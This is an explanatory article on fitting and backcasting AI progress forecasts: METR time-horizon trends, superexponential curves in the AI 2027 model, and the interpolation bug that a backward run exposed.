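# Using past data to set the parameters of AI forecasting models

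## Forecasting models and the past data they use

A quantitative forecast of AI progress is a calculation that starts from a record of what AI systems have managed so far and ends in a date, or a spread of dates, for something they cannot do yet. Forecasters use such calculations to estimate when AI could replace all the programmers at an AI company, and when it could replace the researchers too. Every one of these calculations contains numbers that somebody had to estimate from past data or guess. Forecasters disagree about how to set those numbers, and about whether a good match with the past is much of a reason to trust the dates that come out. (The word "model" does double duty in this field: an AI model is a system such as GPT-5, and a forecasting model is the calculation about such systems.)

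### The parts of a forecast

The simplest forecasts have four parts: a measured trend, a curve, parameters, and a threshold. The trend is one quantity recorded for successive AI systems, and the curve is the mathematical shape the forecaster assumes the trend follows. Parameters are numbers inside a model that need values before the model can make a forecast; a straight line has two, its height and its slope. The threshold is the level of the measured quantity that stands for the milestone, and the forecast is the date at which the curve reaches that level.

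METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, supplies the standard example. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, recorded how long a software task AI systems could complete, counting length in human working time. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, stood at about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Those seven months are the doubling time: the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. Now take a working month of 167 hours as the threshold. For steady growth the sum is

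waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level).

An increase from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 91, or about 6.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, this takes 46 months, so the curve crosses the 167-hour threshold early in 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for the same crossing.

The formula also illustrates what forecasters call sensitivity, or how much a forecast changes when one parameter is changed. Halving the doubling time halves the wait, from 46 months to 23, while halving the threshold shortens it by only one doubling time, or seven months. Even a tenfold error in the measured task lengths would move the date by less than two years.

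A working month is a convenient threshold because it is already expressed as a task length, which the milestones people care about usually are not. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI will fully automate coding. They consider it a huge weakness of the task-length method that nobody knows which length corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite length does. Past data cannot settle this parameter, since nobody has seen the milestone yet. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three-year tasks to one-year tasks because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With steady growth and his four-month doubling time, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

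### How METR measures time horizon

METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes. One task, which METR rates at 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from example files.

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and used the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as each task's length. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

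The last step turns those scores into a single number per system. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, and h and β are parameters fitted separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a system with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes has an 80% chance on a task of about 22 minutes, a 64% chance on the 56-minute script, and a 22% chance on a task of eight hours.

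People often misread the 50% time horizon. It measures the length of tasks by how long people take to do them, not how long an AI can work unattended, as METR points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI systems typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance of completing every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison are closer to new contractors than to people who know the code. When Kwa and colleagues timed both groups on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained it.

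Despite all this, time horizon became the main series that forecasters extrapolate. AI systems soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary benchmark (a standard test), which then can't distinguish between them. Time horizon puts GPT-2, at two seconds, on the same scale as o3. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) says that it provides a common measure for very different kinds of task and shows a strikingly clear trend. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the points lie close to a straight line, and the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes starting from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raising her median to 24 hours because growth might recently have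 sped up. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, although critical of the time-horizon chart, acknowledges that AI publications, including Transformer, cite it regularly.

The straight-line trend depends on how task difficulty is measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises roughly linearly elsewhere. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A run of quick doublings may partly reflect the range where difficulty hardly rises. The scale is also limited by its longest tasks, and METR added much longer ones in November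 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. Many forecasters doubt that the doubling time will stay constant, so the models below add a parameter, the doubling factor d. It is the ratio of each doubling's length to that of the one before. If the next doubling takes six months and d is 0.9, the one after takes 5.4 months and the one after that about 4.9. Growth is called superexponential when successive doublings get shorter like this. If d is 1, growth is exponential, and if d is above 1, successive doublings get longer.

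### The AI 2027 model and the AI Futures Model

AI 2027 is a scenario of the near future that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model behind it, and forecasters at the company FutureSearch ran the model with their own numbers. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends METR's trend. Another starts from the date when AI systems will top out on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. In both versions, AI speeds up its own development along the way. The AI R&D progress multiplier sets how many times faster AI research goes with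 AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 2, a year's worth of progress takes six months.

The same group released a successor, the AI Futures Model, at the end of 2025, and Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and colleagues updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. The model also forecasts how long AI will take after that to surpass the best human researchers and reach superintelligence. It is a larger simulation than its predecessor, and its horizon trend is measured against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so tripling training compute and doubling efficiency increases effective compute sixfold.

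In August 2026 the group added a second way to set the AC threshold, which Lifland and colleagues now prefer to time horizon. The new method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1, and going from 1.25 to 1.5 counts as one doubling.

Coding uplift and the progress multiplier are easy to confuse. Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers also wait for computing time and have to choose which experiments are worth running. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress that speeding up overall progress by some factor is much more significant than raising staff productivity by the same factor.

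Neither quantity is easy to observe. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people with a newer AI model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one. This is a 1.8-fold speed-up over the older AI, but it doesn't show how either group would have done with no AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined something close to the multiplier inside a working company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

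### Estimating, choosing and checking

Forecasters use past data in three ways. They estimate parameters, as Kwa and colleagues did when they fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizons and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They choose between models, as METR did when it compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on the record from 2019 to March 2025 and kept the exponential because it fitted much better. They also check whether a finished model roughly matches the past.

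Checks of that last kind rely on retrodiction, which here means whatever a model implies about the past, whether or not anyone fitted the model to that past. Historians use the word more strictly. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) use it to mean a prediction about past facts that the historian does not yet know, such as the contents of a closed archive. For example, one historian concluded that Churchill and Roosevelt's friendship had effectively settled the question of Britain's First World War debts in 1940, but documents later found in archives showed that the debts caused friction for decades afterwards. The claim could turn out wrong because the historian had not seen those documents, whereas people who forecast AI have nearly always seen the record before they build a model.

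A backcast is a retrodiction made by setting a model to present conditions and running it backwards in time. For example, o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months until then, it would have been about four seconds in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. METR measured two seconds for GPT-2, which is close on a scale that runs from seconds to hours. With a doubling time of four months, the backcast gives about a fiftieth of a second. A miss that large may mean that four months is wrong or that growth sped up during the period, and the backcast alone isn't enough to determine which.

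In futures studies, "backcasting" has an older and quite different meaning. It means starting from a desired future and working back to the steps that would lead to it. The term came out of energy policy around 1980. For example, a planner might imagine a country that burns no coal in 2050, then work out what it must have built by 2040 and therefore what it must begin by 2030. The result is a plan, which cannot be proved wrong by past data.

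The GPT-2 backcast is a weak test because GPT-2 was one of the data points used to derive the seven-month figure. A match supports a model only to the extent that the model could have missed, and fitting the model to a point makes a large miss there less likely. A textbook result gives the size of this effect. Suppose the true trend has the shape that the forecaster assumes, the measurements scatter around it independently with variance σ², and ordinary least squares fits p parameters to n points. The expected average squared error is then σ²(1 − p/n) on those points and σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh measurements for the same dates. With twelve points and two parameters, these errors are 0.83σ² and 1.17σ². With six parameters, they are 0.5σ² and 1.5σ², so the six-parameter curve fits the old data more closely than the two-parameter curve but predicts new data less accurately on average.

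Choosing between models using the data used to fit them has the same flaw. A curve with an adjustable d includes the exponential as a special case, so its best fit will always match the data at least as well as the exponential's, whether or not growth is superexponential.

The usual remedy is a held-out test, also called a hindcast or backtest, in which the forecaster fits the model to the earlier part of a record and scores it on the later part. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits the trend in METR's series only to AI models released before coding agents took off and compares the line with later AI models. It adds that such a test cannot validate the future path. The later data stay independent only if they play no part in the choice of forecasting model. A forecaster who tries curves until one passes has used those data to choose it and needs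 new data to test it. New data are scarce. The first METR trend was based on twelve frontier AI models, and setting four aside leaves eight to fit.

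## Fitting a growth curve to a short record

### From a list of horizons to a doubling time

Fitting an exponential to a dozen points takes only a few lines of arithmetic. If the horizon doubles every T0, then

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T0),

where H0 is the horizon on some starting date and t is the time since then. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the curve into a straight line:

log₂ H = log₂ H0 + t/T0.

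The slope of the line is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is one divided by the slope. Ordinary least squares picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Because these distances are in logarithms, an error of a factor of two counts the same for a two-second horizon as for a two-hour one.

Six AI models are enough to illustrate the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% time horizons of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 (March 2023), 3.6 for its November 2023 version, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 121 for o3 (April 2025), 214 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The base-2 logarithms of these horizons range from 1.8 to 8.3. A least-squares line fitted to the logarithms by release date rises 0.0073 doublings a day, a doubling time of 137 days. METR's own fit, to 11 frontier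 models released since 2023, gives 131 days.

The confidence interval depends on how far the points scatter around the line. For these six points, the textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 106 to 192 days. The interval is lopsided because the formula puts equal margins around the slope, and the doubling time is the slope's reciprocal. METR reports 107 to 161 days for its 11 models, but it uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws task families, tasks and runs at random from the existing ones, re-estimates every horizon, and refits the line. METR's interval therefore shows how much the estimated doubling time might change with a fresh set of tasks of the same kind. Both methods assume that the true trend is a straight line.

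A high R², the usual measure of fit, is weak support for that assumption. Kwa and colleagues defend their plain exponential partly by citing its R² of at least 0.96. But R² measures scatter relative to the whole range of the data, and horizons range over many doublings. The six-point line above also has an R² of 0.96, yet its points typically miss it by a factor of about 1.5, which is enough scatter that a curved line could also fit.

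### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The superexponential curve in AI 2027's model comes from a geometric series. If the first doubling takes T0 and the doubling factor is d, then n doublings take

T0 + T0·d + T0·d² + … + T0·d^(n−1) = T0(1 − d^n)/(1 − d).

When d is below 1, d^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never gets past T0/(1 − d). An unlimited number of doublings fits into that finite time, and at the end of it the horizon is infinite. Solving for the horizon at time t gives

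H(t) = H0 × (1 − (1 − d)t/T0)^(ln 2/ln d).

The exponent is negative, so H grows without limit as the bracket falls to zero.

AI 2027's central values were an 80% horizon of 15 minutes at the start of the simulation in 2025, a first doubling of 4.5 months, and a d of 0.9. The first ten doublings take 29 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours. All the remaining doublings take less than 16 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start.

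AI 2027's forecasters had described this curve only in words. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, worked out the formula and used it to calculate the horizon in 2030. The result was −2542 − 11372i, a complex number, because the bracket is negative by then. The curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period, as titotal allows, and the AI 2027 model stops using it once the horizon reaches the threshold for a superhuman coder. But it is an odd curve to pick without a specific argument, and titotal found none in the forecast.

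The time until the curve reaches infinity, T0/(1 − d), does not depend on the starting value H0, so a forecaster could start the curve at a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes and get the same date. It depends strongly on how much each doubling time shrinks: if each is 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months instead of 45.

Growth can also be superexponential without ever reaching infinity. With a d of 0.9, the horizon's growth per day is proportional to H^1.15, and any power above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. Under other rules, growth per day also rises more than in proportion to H, but too slowly for H to reach infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that whether a process reaches infinity depends on how its growth rate responds at every level, however high, and that no finite stretch of data can establish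 this. Evidence that doublings have been getting shorter is therefore not yet evidence for an infinity date. The paper adds that time horizon is probably the wrong measure for studying intelligence explosions, since it could become infinite while other measures of intelligence did not.

### Two curves through the same points

To find out how much METR's record could settle, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to its 11 points. One is the curve above, with H0 = 9.5 minutes, T0 = 0.3855 years and a shrinkage of 8.38% per doubling (a d of 0.9162). The other, which titotal named "quadexp", puts a squared term in the exponent:

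H(t) = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²), with t in years.

Its doublings also get shorter, but they never shrink to nothing in finite time. Both curves have three adjustable parameters, and titotal found the difference in fit negligible. Putting years into the two formulas gives these horizons:

| Years from the start (2025) | Geometric curve | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
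| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 4 working months | 27 hours |
| 4 | 800 working years | 5 working weeks |
| 4.6 | infinite | 4 working months |

Over the six years of data, the curves never differ by more than about 15%. METR's original 95% intervals for single AI models typically spanned a factor of three or more, so the record gives no basis for preferring either curve. Statistical penalties for extra parameters don't help either, because both curves have three parameters. Even in the second year after the start, the curves differ only by a factor of about 3.5, which one noisy measurement could hide.

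*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's task results with different methods and came to much the same result. It fitted four shapes with a Bayesian model, and all four fitted equally well. A straight line in the logarithm gives a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a horizon of 125 years, while a quadratic gives July 2028 to March 2032. The ranges overlap, but the quadratic's starts almost three years earlier.

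Curves that level off are just as hard to rule out. Kwa and colleagues point out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so until growth begins to slow, it is almost impossible to tell from the data when it will stop or for how long. AI 2027 faced this problem when it fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores and had to guess the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues kept the exponential partly because more complex curves often have large uncertainties. That is a reasonable way to describe the record, but it doesn't make the exponential more likely to hold for the next ten doublings.

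The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts titotal's demonstration that many lines fit the data, and bases its preference for superexponential growth on other arguments. The group argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which it could reach with finite effective compute only if successive doublings of the horizon took less and less compute. The group also expects skills to carry over between long tasks, so that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes less new ability than going from one minute to two.

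Both arguments can be disputed. METR measures whether an AI succeeds at a task, not whether it beats a person, so an AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling on longer tasks. AI 2027's own write-up conceded this. On how skills carry over, titotal suspects the opposite is true of language models, because they have far more examples and tutorials to learn from for short tasks than for long ones. Cotra's view is closer to the AI Futures Project's, but for a different reason. A month-long software project, unlike a one-hour bug fix, can be split into pieces that several workers do at once, so an AI that reliably managed 80-hour tasks might be able to make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it.

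If these arguments are right, they make a d below 1 more likely at some point, but they don't establish its value or when the shortening starts. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) agrees there is a good case for eventual superexponential growth, but says there is little data on exactly how superexponential it will be.

### Which years to fit

A forecaster who chooses a plain exponential still has to decide where the record should begin. METR's figures show how much this choice affects the forecast. The last column below uses the Time Horizon 1.1 doubling times to extrapolate from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to a working month of 167 hours.

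| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

Starting the fit in 2019 assumes that the rate has been constant since then and that the fast doublings since 2024 are scatter that will average out. Starting it in 2024 assumes that something changed permanently around then and that earlier models are no longer relevant to the rate. A forecaster can also fit a curve with an adjustable d, which treats the speed-up as gradual and continuing. All three approaches fit the data tolerably but lead to very different forecasts.

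A short window also makes the estimated slope less precise. With evenly spaced points, halving the window halves both the number of points and the time they span, which raises the standard error of the slope by a factor of 2.8. METR gives an interval for the doubling time since 2023 but not for the one since 2024.

By August 2025 the data showed a modest speed-up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought much larger training runs might produce eight-hour horizons by then, but they had not. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5, partly because new models had kept to the fast trend since 2024.

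Whether to trust the fast trend depends on what caused it. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 figures, estimates growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If so, a rate fitted to the recent points would be right for a year or two but too high for a forecast that runs to 2030. Kwa and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that training models to act as agents might have been a one-time boost.

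Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested several series for a break in trend. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have focused much of their reinforcement learning. It found none on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but that result is weak because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results are decent evidence that the rate of progress changed in programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence of a general change.

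Some of the apparent speed-up may also come from the dates. METR's chart places each AI model at its public release, and the delay before release seems to have shrunk. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training run ended, while Grok 3 took about one month. As titotal explained, if companies held early models back for longer, those models belong earlier on the chart, and the true trend is less steep than it looks. AI 2027 had cited the shrinking delay as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but Lifland agreed to drop that argument. The size of the correction is hard to know, since OpenAI probably kept improving GPT-4 during those seven months.

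The choice of growth rate can quickly make a forecast wrong. In January 2026, Cotra gave most weight to the long-run rate and put her 80th percentile for the end-of-year time horizon at about 40 hours. By early March, after METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

### How far to trust each point

METR could build the long record only by joining three sets of tasks: very short tasks, a selection from its HCAST suite of software tasks, and RE-Bench. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds depends on the short tasks, while the horizons of recent models depend on the long ones. The slope from 2019 to 2025 therefore compares results on different tests. The AI Futures Project likewise describes the series as a single, noisily measured trend that stitches together benchmarks with differing properties.

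The oldest points are the most doubtful, and they strongly affect the slope because they lie far from the rest. A chart published with AI 2027 left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and its makers told titotal that horizons so short were not meaningful. But the chart kept GPT-3.5, which had an 80% horizon of eight seconds, compared with two seconds for GPT-3. It is hard to see why eight seconds would be meaningful if two seconds is not, and restoring the missing points made the curve look worse. There may be good reasons to drop such points, but a forecaster should choose the rule for dropping them before seeing how it changes the fit.

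METR revised the series in January 2026. Time Horizon 1.1 enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, corrected or removed faulty ones, and moved the tests to new software. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR has published horizons of 94, 110 and 121 minutes for o3 at different times. As the table above shows, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used mostly the same AI models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The change of software had a relatively small effect.

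The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but this offers limited reassurance because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Retesting them would have required large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. With those early points fixed, the GPT-4 models lower and the latest models higher, the series curves upwards more than before, and METR reports a slightly less linear fit. Anyone estimating d from both versions would have found stronger superexponential growth in the newer one, for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

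The human times behind the scale are uncertain too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts supplied the lengths of 29% of the tasks because METR had no valid measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how this uncertainty affects the final figures. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error of 2.3 times amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent rate.

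Errors that grow with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the trend would look slower than it should.

Repeated runs of the same task add less information than independent runs would, because an AI usually succeeds every time or fails every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous, whereas a model like METR's, which treats runs as independent, would predict about 60%. The number of different tasks near an AI's horizon therefore matters more than the number of runs, and there may be very few such tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no successes between two and four hours, a range with only six tasks, most of them from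 cybersecurity contests. It suggests that Anthropic may have held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons, and points out that a company could lengthen its AI's horizon by training on such contests.

One of Nguyen and Fithian's results, however, supports the trend. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, based on which tasks it solved and how hard those tasks were for AI models generally. After rescaling, these scores almost coincide with METR's published horizons. The steady rise on METR's chart is therefore unlikely to come from the human timings alone, even if "minutes" is a questionable name for the units.

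### Running out of long tasks

A curve fitted to a short window depends on the latest points, which in 2026 became the least certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. For Opus 4.5, measured on the same version of the suite, the interval was 2.8 to 12.2 hours, a little over two doublings.

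The interval widened because the suite had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. METR needs failures on longer tasks as well as successes on shorter ones to estimate a 50% horizon. Cotra counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in the data, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Many of the long tasks also have guessed lengths, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. An ordinary least-squares fit gives a point like this the same weight as one with a much narrower interval, so a forecaster who wants a recent doubling time should at least weight the points by their precision.

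METR added points to this version of the chart until May 2026, ending with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and published its next update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while AI models do less well on work that requires judgement. METR staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The November results thus support extending an exponential trend for tasks that a computer can check, but they include no comparable trend for research judgement, which a forecast of automated AI research also needs.

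The longer tasks bring back the problem of joining different tests. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that the relation between human time and difficulty may not be the same above 30 hours as below it. If difficulty again rises little with human time, as it does between two and 30 minutes, a curve with an adjustable d would show superexponential growth. Progress across the same AI models would seem to slow if difficulty instead rises steeply.

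## Running the AI 2027 model backwards

METR's record isn't enough to determine which growth curve a forecaster should use, and the AI 2027 model added to its curve the assumption that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In June 2025 titotal tested the curve and this assumption together by running the published model backwards. The argument for doing so was that 2025 is not a special year. If the equations correctly describe how AI help speeds up research, a simulation started in 2022 should give the same relative speeds as one started in 2025, and the equations should give sensible answers for the years in between.

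### Reversing the time step

The AI 2027 model counts progress in "2024 months", the amount of progress AI made in one month at its 2024 pace. The time horizon curve sets how many of these months lie between the start of the simulation and the superhuman coder. With Lifland's central values the figure is roughly 60. Without any further speedup, that would take 60 months on the calendar too. The program shortens the wait by letting AI speed up software research:

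software speed = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^(p/60).

Here p is the progress made since the start, 1.1 is the AI R&D progress multiplier at the start, and 8.5 is Lifland's median for the multiplier once a superhuman coder exists. The program averages this speed with a compute term that stays at 1, because better algorithms don't add chips. It then adds the day's progress to p and calculates a slightly higher speed for the next day.

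The 1.1 comes from Jurkovic's estimate that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster from 2022 to 2024. The geometric mean of 3% and 30% is about 9.5%.

To backcast, titotal made the time step negative, so that each simulated day subtracted progress. With Jurkovic's central values, the progress multiplier came out at about 0.6 in 2022, whichever growth curve the model used. A multiplier below 1 would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down, but Jurkovic believed they had helped a little.

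The mismatch is worse for software speed alone. titotal plotted overall speed, which is the average of software speed and a compute term of 1, so an overall speed of 0.6 means software speed must have been about 0.2. Taken literally, researchers in 2022 were working at a fifth of the speed they would have managed without AI. Further back, software speed falls towards zero and overall speed towards 0.5.

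The problem appears even in a short backcast. With Lifland's values, going back less than three months from the start of the simulation brings software speed below 1. The group had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

### The interpolation bug

titotal first asked whether different parameters could rescue the equation. For the multiplier to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17, which means AI would hardly speed up research even after it had automated coding. titotal concluded that the equation itself was bad.

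The AI Futures Project agreed that the output was wrong but traced it to a bug. The code interpolated between the logarithms of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate between the logarithms of 0.1 and 7.5, the amounts by which the multipliers exceed 1, and then add the 1 back:

software speed = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^(p/60).

The 1 stands for what people would achieve without AI, and only the part that AI adds grows or shrinks. When the model runs backwards, the AI part shrinks towards zero, so the multiplier can never fall below 1. Lifland chose this rule because of an intuition that doubling the percentage speedup is about equally hard at every level.

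The two formulas give these multipliers:

| Share of the way to a superhuman coder | Published code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| −½ | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 (start of simulation) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| ¼ | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| ½ | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| ¾ | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The formulas give the same values at the start and at the superhuman coder, the only points where the forecasters had entered numbers, so checking the inputs would not have revealed the bug. The backcast revealed it because the published formula gives impossible values before the start. Between the two points, the formula's values are too high but not obviously wrong, because a multiplier of 3 at some future date is possible.

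But the values in between affect the forecast. With the numbers above, 60 months of progress take about 31 calendar months under the published formula and 39 under the intended one, a difference of almost eight months. The difference was similar in the AI Futures Project's full simulation, which draws the parameters at random many times. Fixing the bug alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

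The forecast moved further after the group corrected problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few improvements of its own. With all the changes included, Lifland's median in the time horizon version went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The bug that the backcast exposed accounts for about a third of the 27-month shift.

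The second formula gives sensible past values, but it deserves little credit for that if Lifland chose it only after the first one failed. Lifland says it was the intended formula all along. The best evidence for this is that the original code stored each multiplier as its excess over 1, which would be strange for someone planning to interpolate the whole multiplier. The group admits that its write-ups were too imprecise to settle the matter.

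The group itself pointed out a second flaw, which the repair did not fix. A multiplier of 1.1 means progress is 10% faster than with no AI, but the model applied it to months of 2024 progress, when researchers already had some AI help. The group estimates that the multiplier during 2024 was roughly 1.03 to 1.08, so the speedup at the start of the simulation should have been about 2–7% relative to that year, not 10%.

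### Six people's guesses about the past

Nobody has measured the progress multiplier for past years, so the AI Futures Project had to test the intended formula against guesses. Before looking at the new backcast, it collected estimates of the multiplier for earlier AI models from Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three research fellows working with the project, with GPT-2 as the baseline at 1. It then took the geometric mean of the amounts by which their estimates exceeded 1, which was 0.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran the formula backwards from 1.09. The resulting curve didn't match the earlier estimates exactly but stayed within their uncertainty.

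Collecting the guesses first was good practice, since nobody could adjust them to suit the curve. But all six people had ties to the group or its forecast, and the test can only show that the formula matches their beliefs. The test was also easy in one respect. The formula cannot go below 1 and the group had fixed its latest value at 1.09, so every past value had to fall between those two numbers.

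The group also tried drawing the line through two past estimates, 1.0008 for GPT-3 and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extending it forwards by 60 months. It thought the result looked pretty good for such a simple method. The excess grew about 110-fold between the two estimates, in just under five years. Another 60 months at that rate would bring the multiplier to about 14, compared with Lifland's 8.5. However, if GPT-3 had sped up research by 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the same method would give about 6. Nobody can tell from memory which speedup is right, so the past estimates are very weak evidence of how large the multiplier will get.

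### Why the better curve became the worse one

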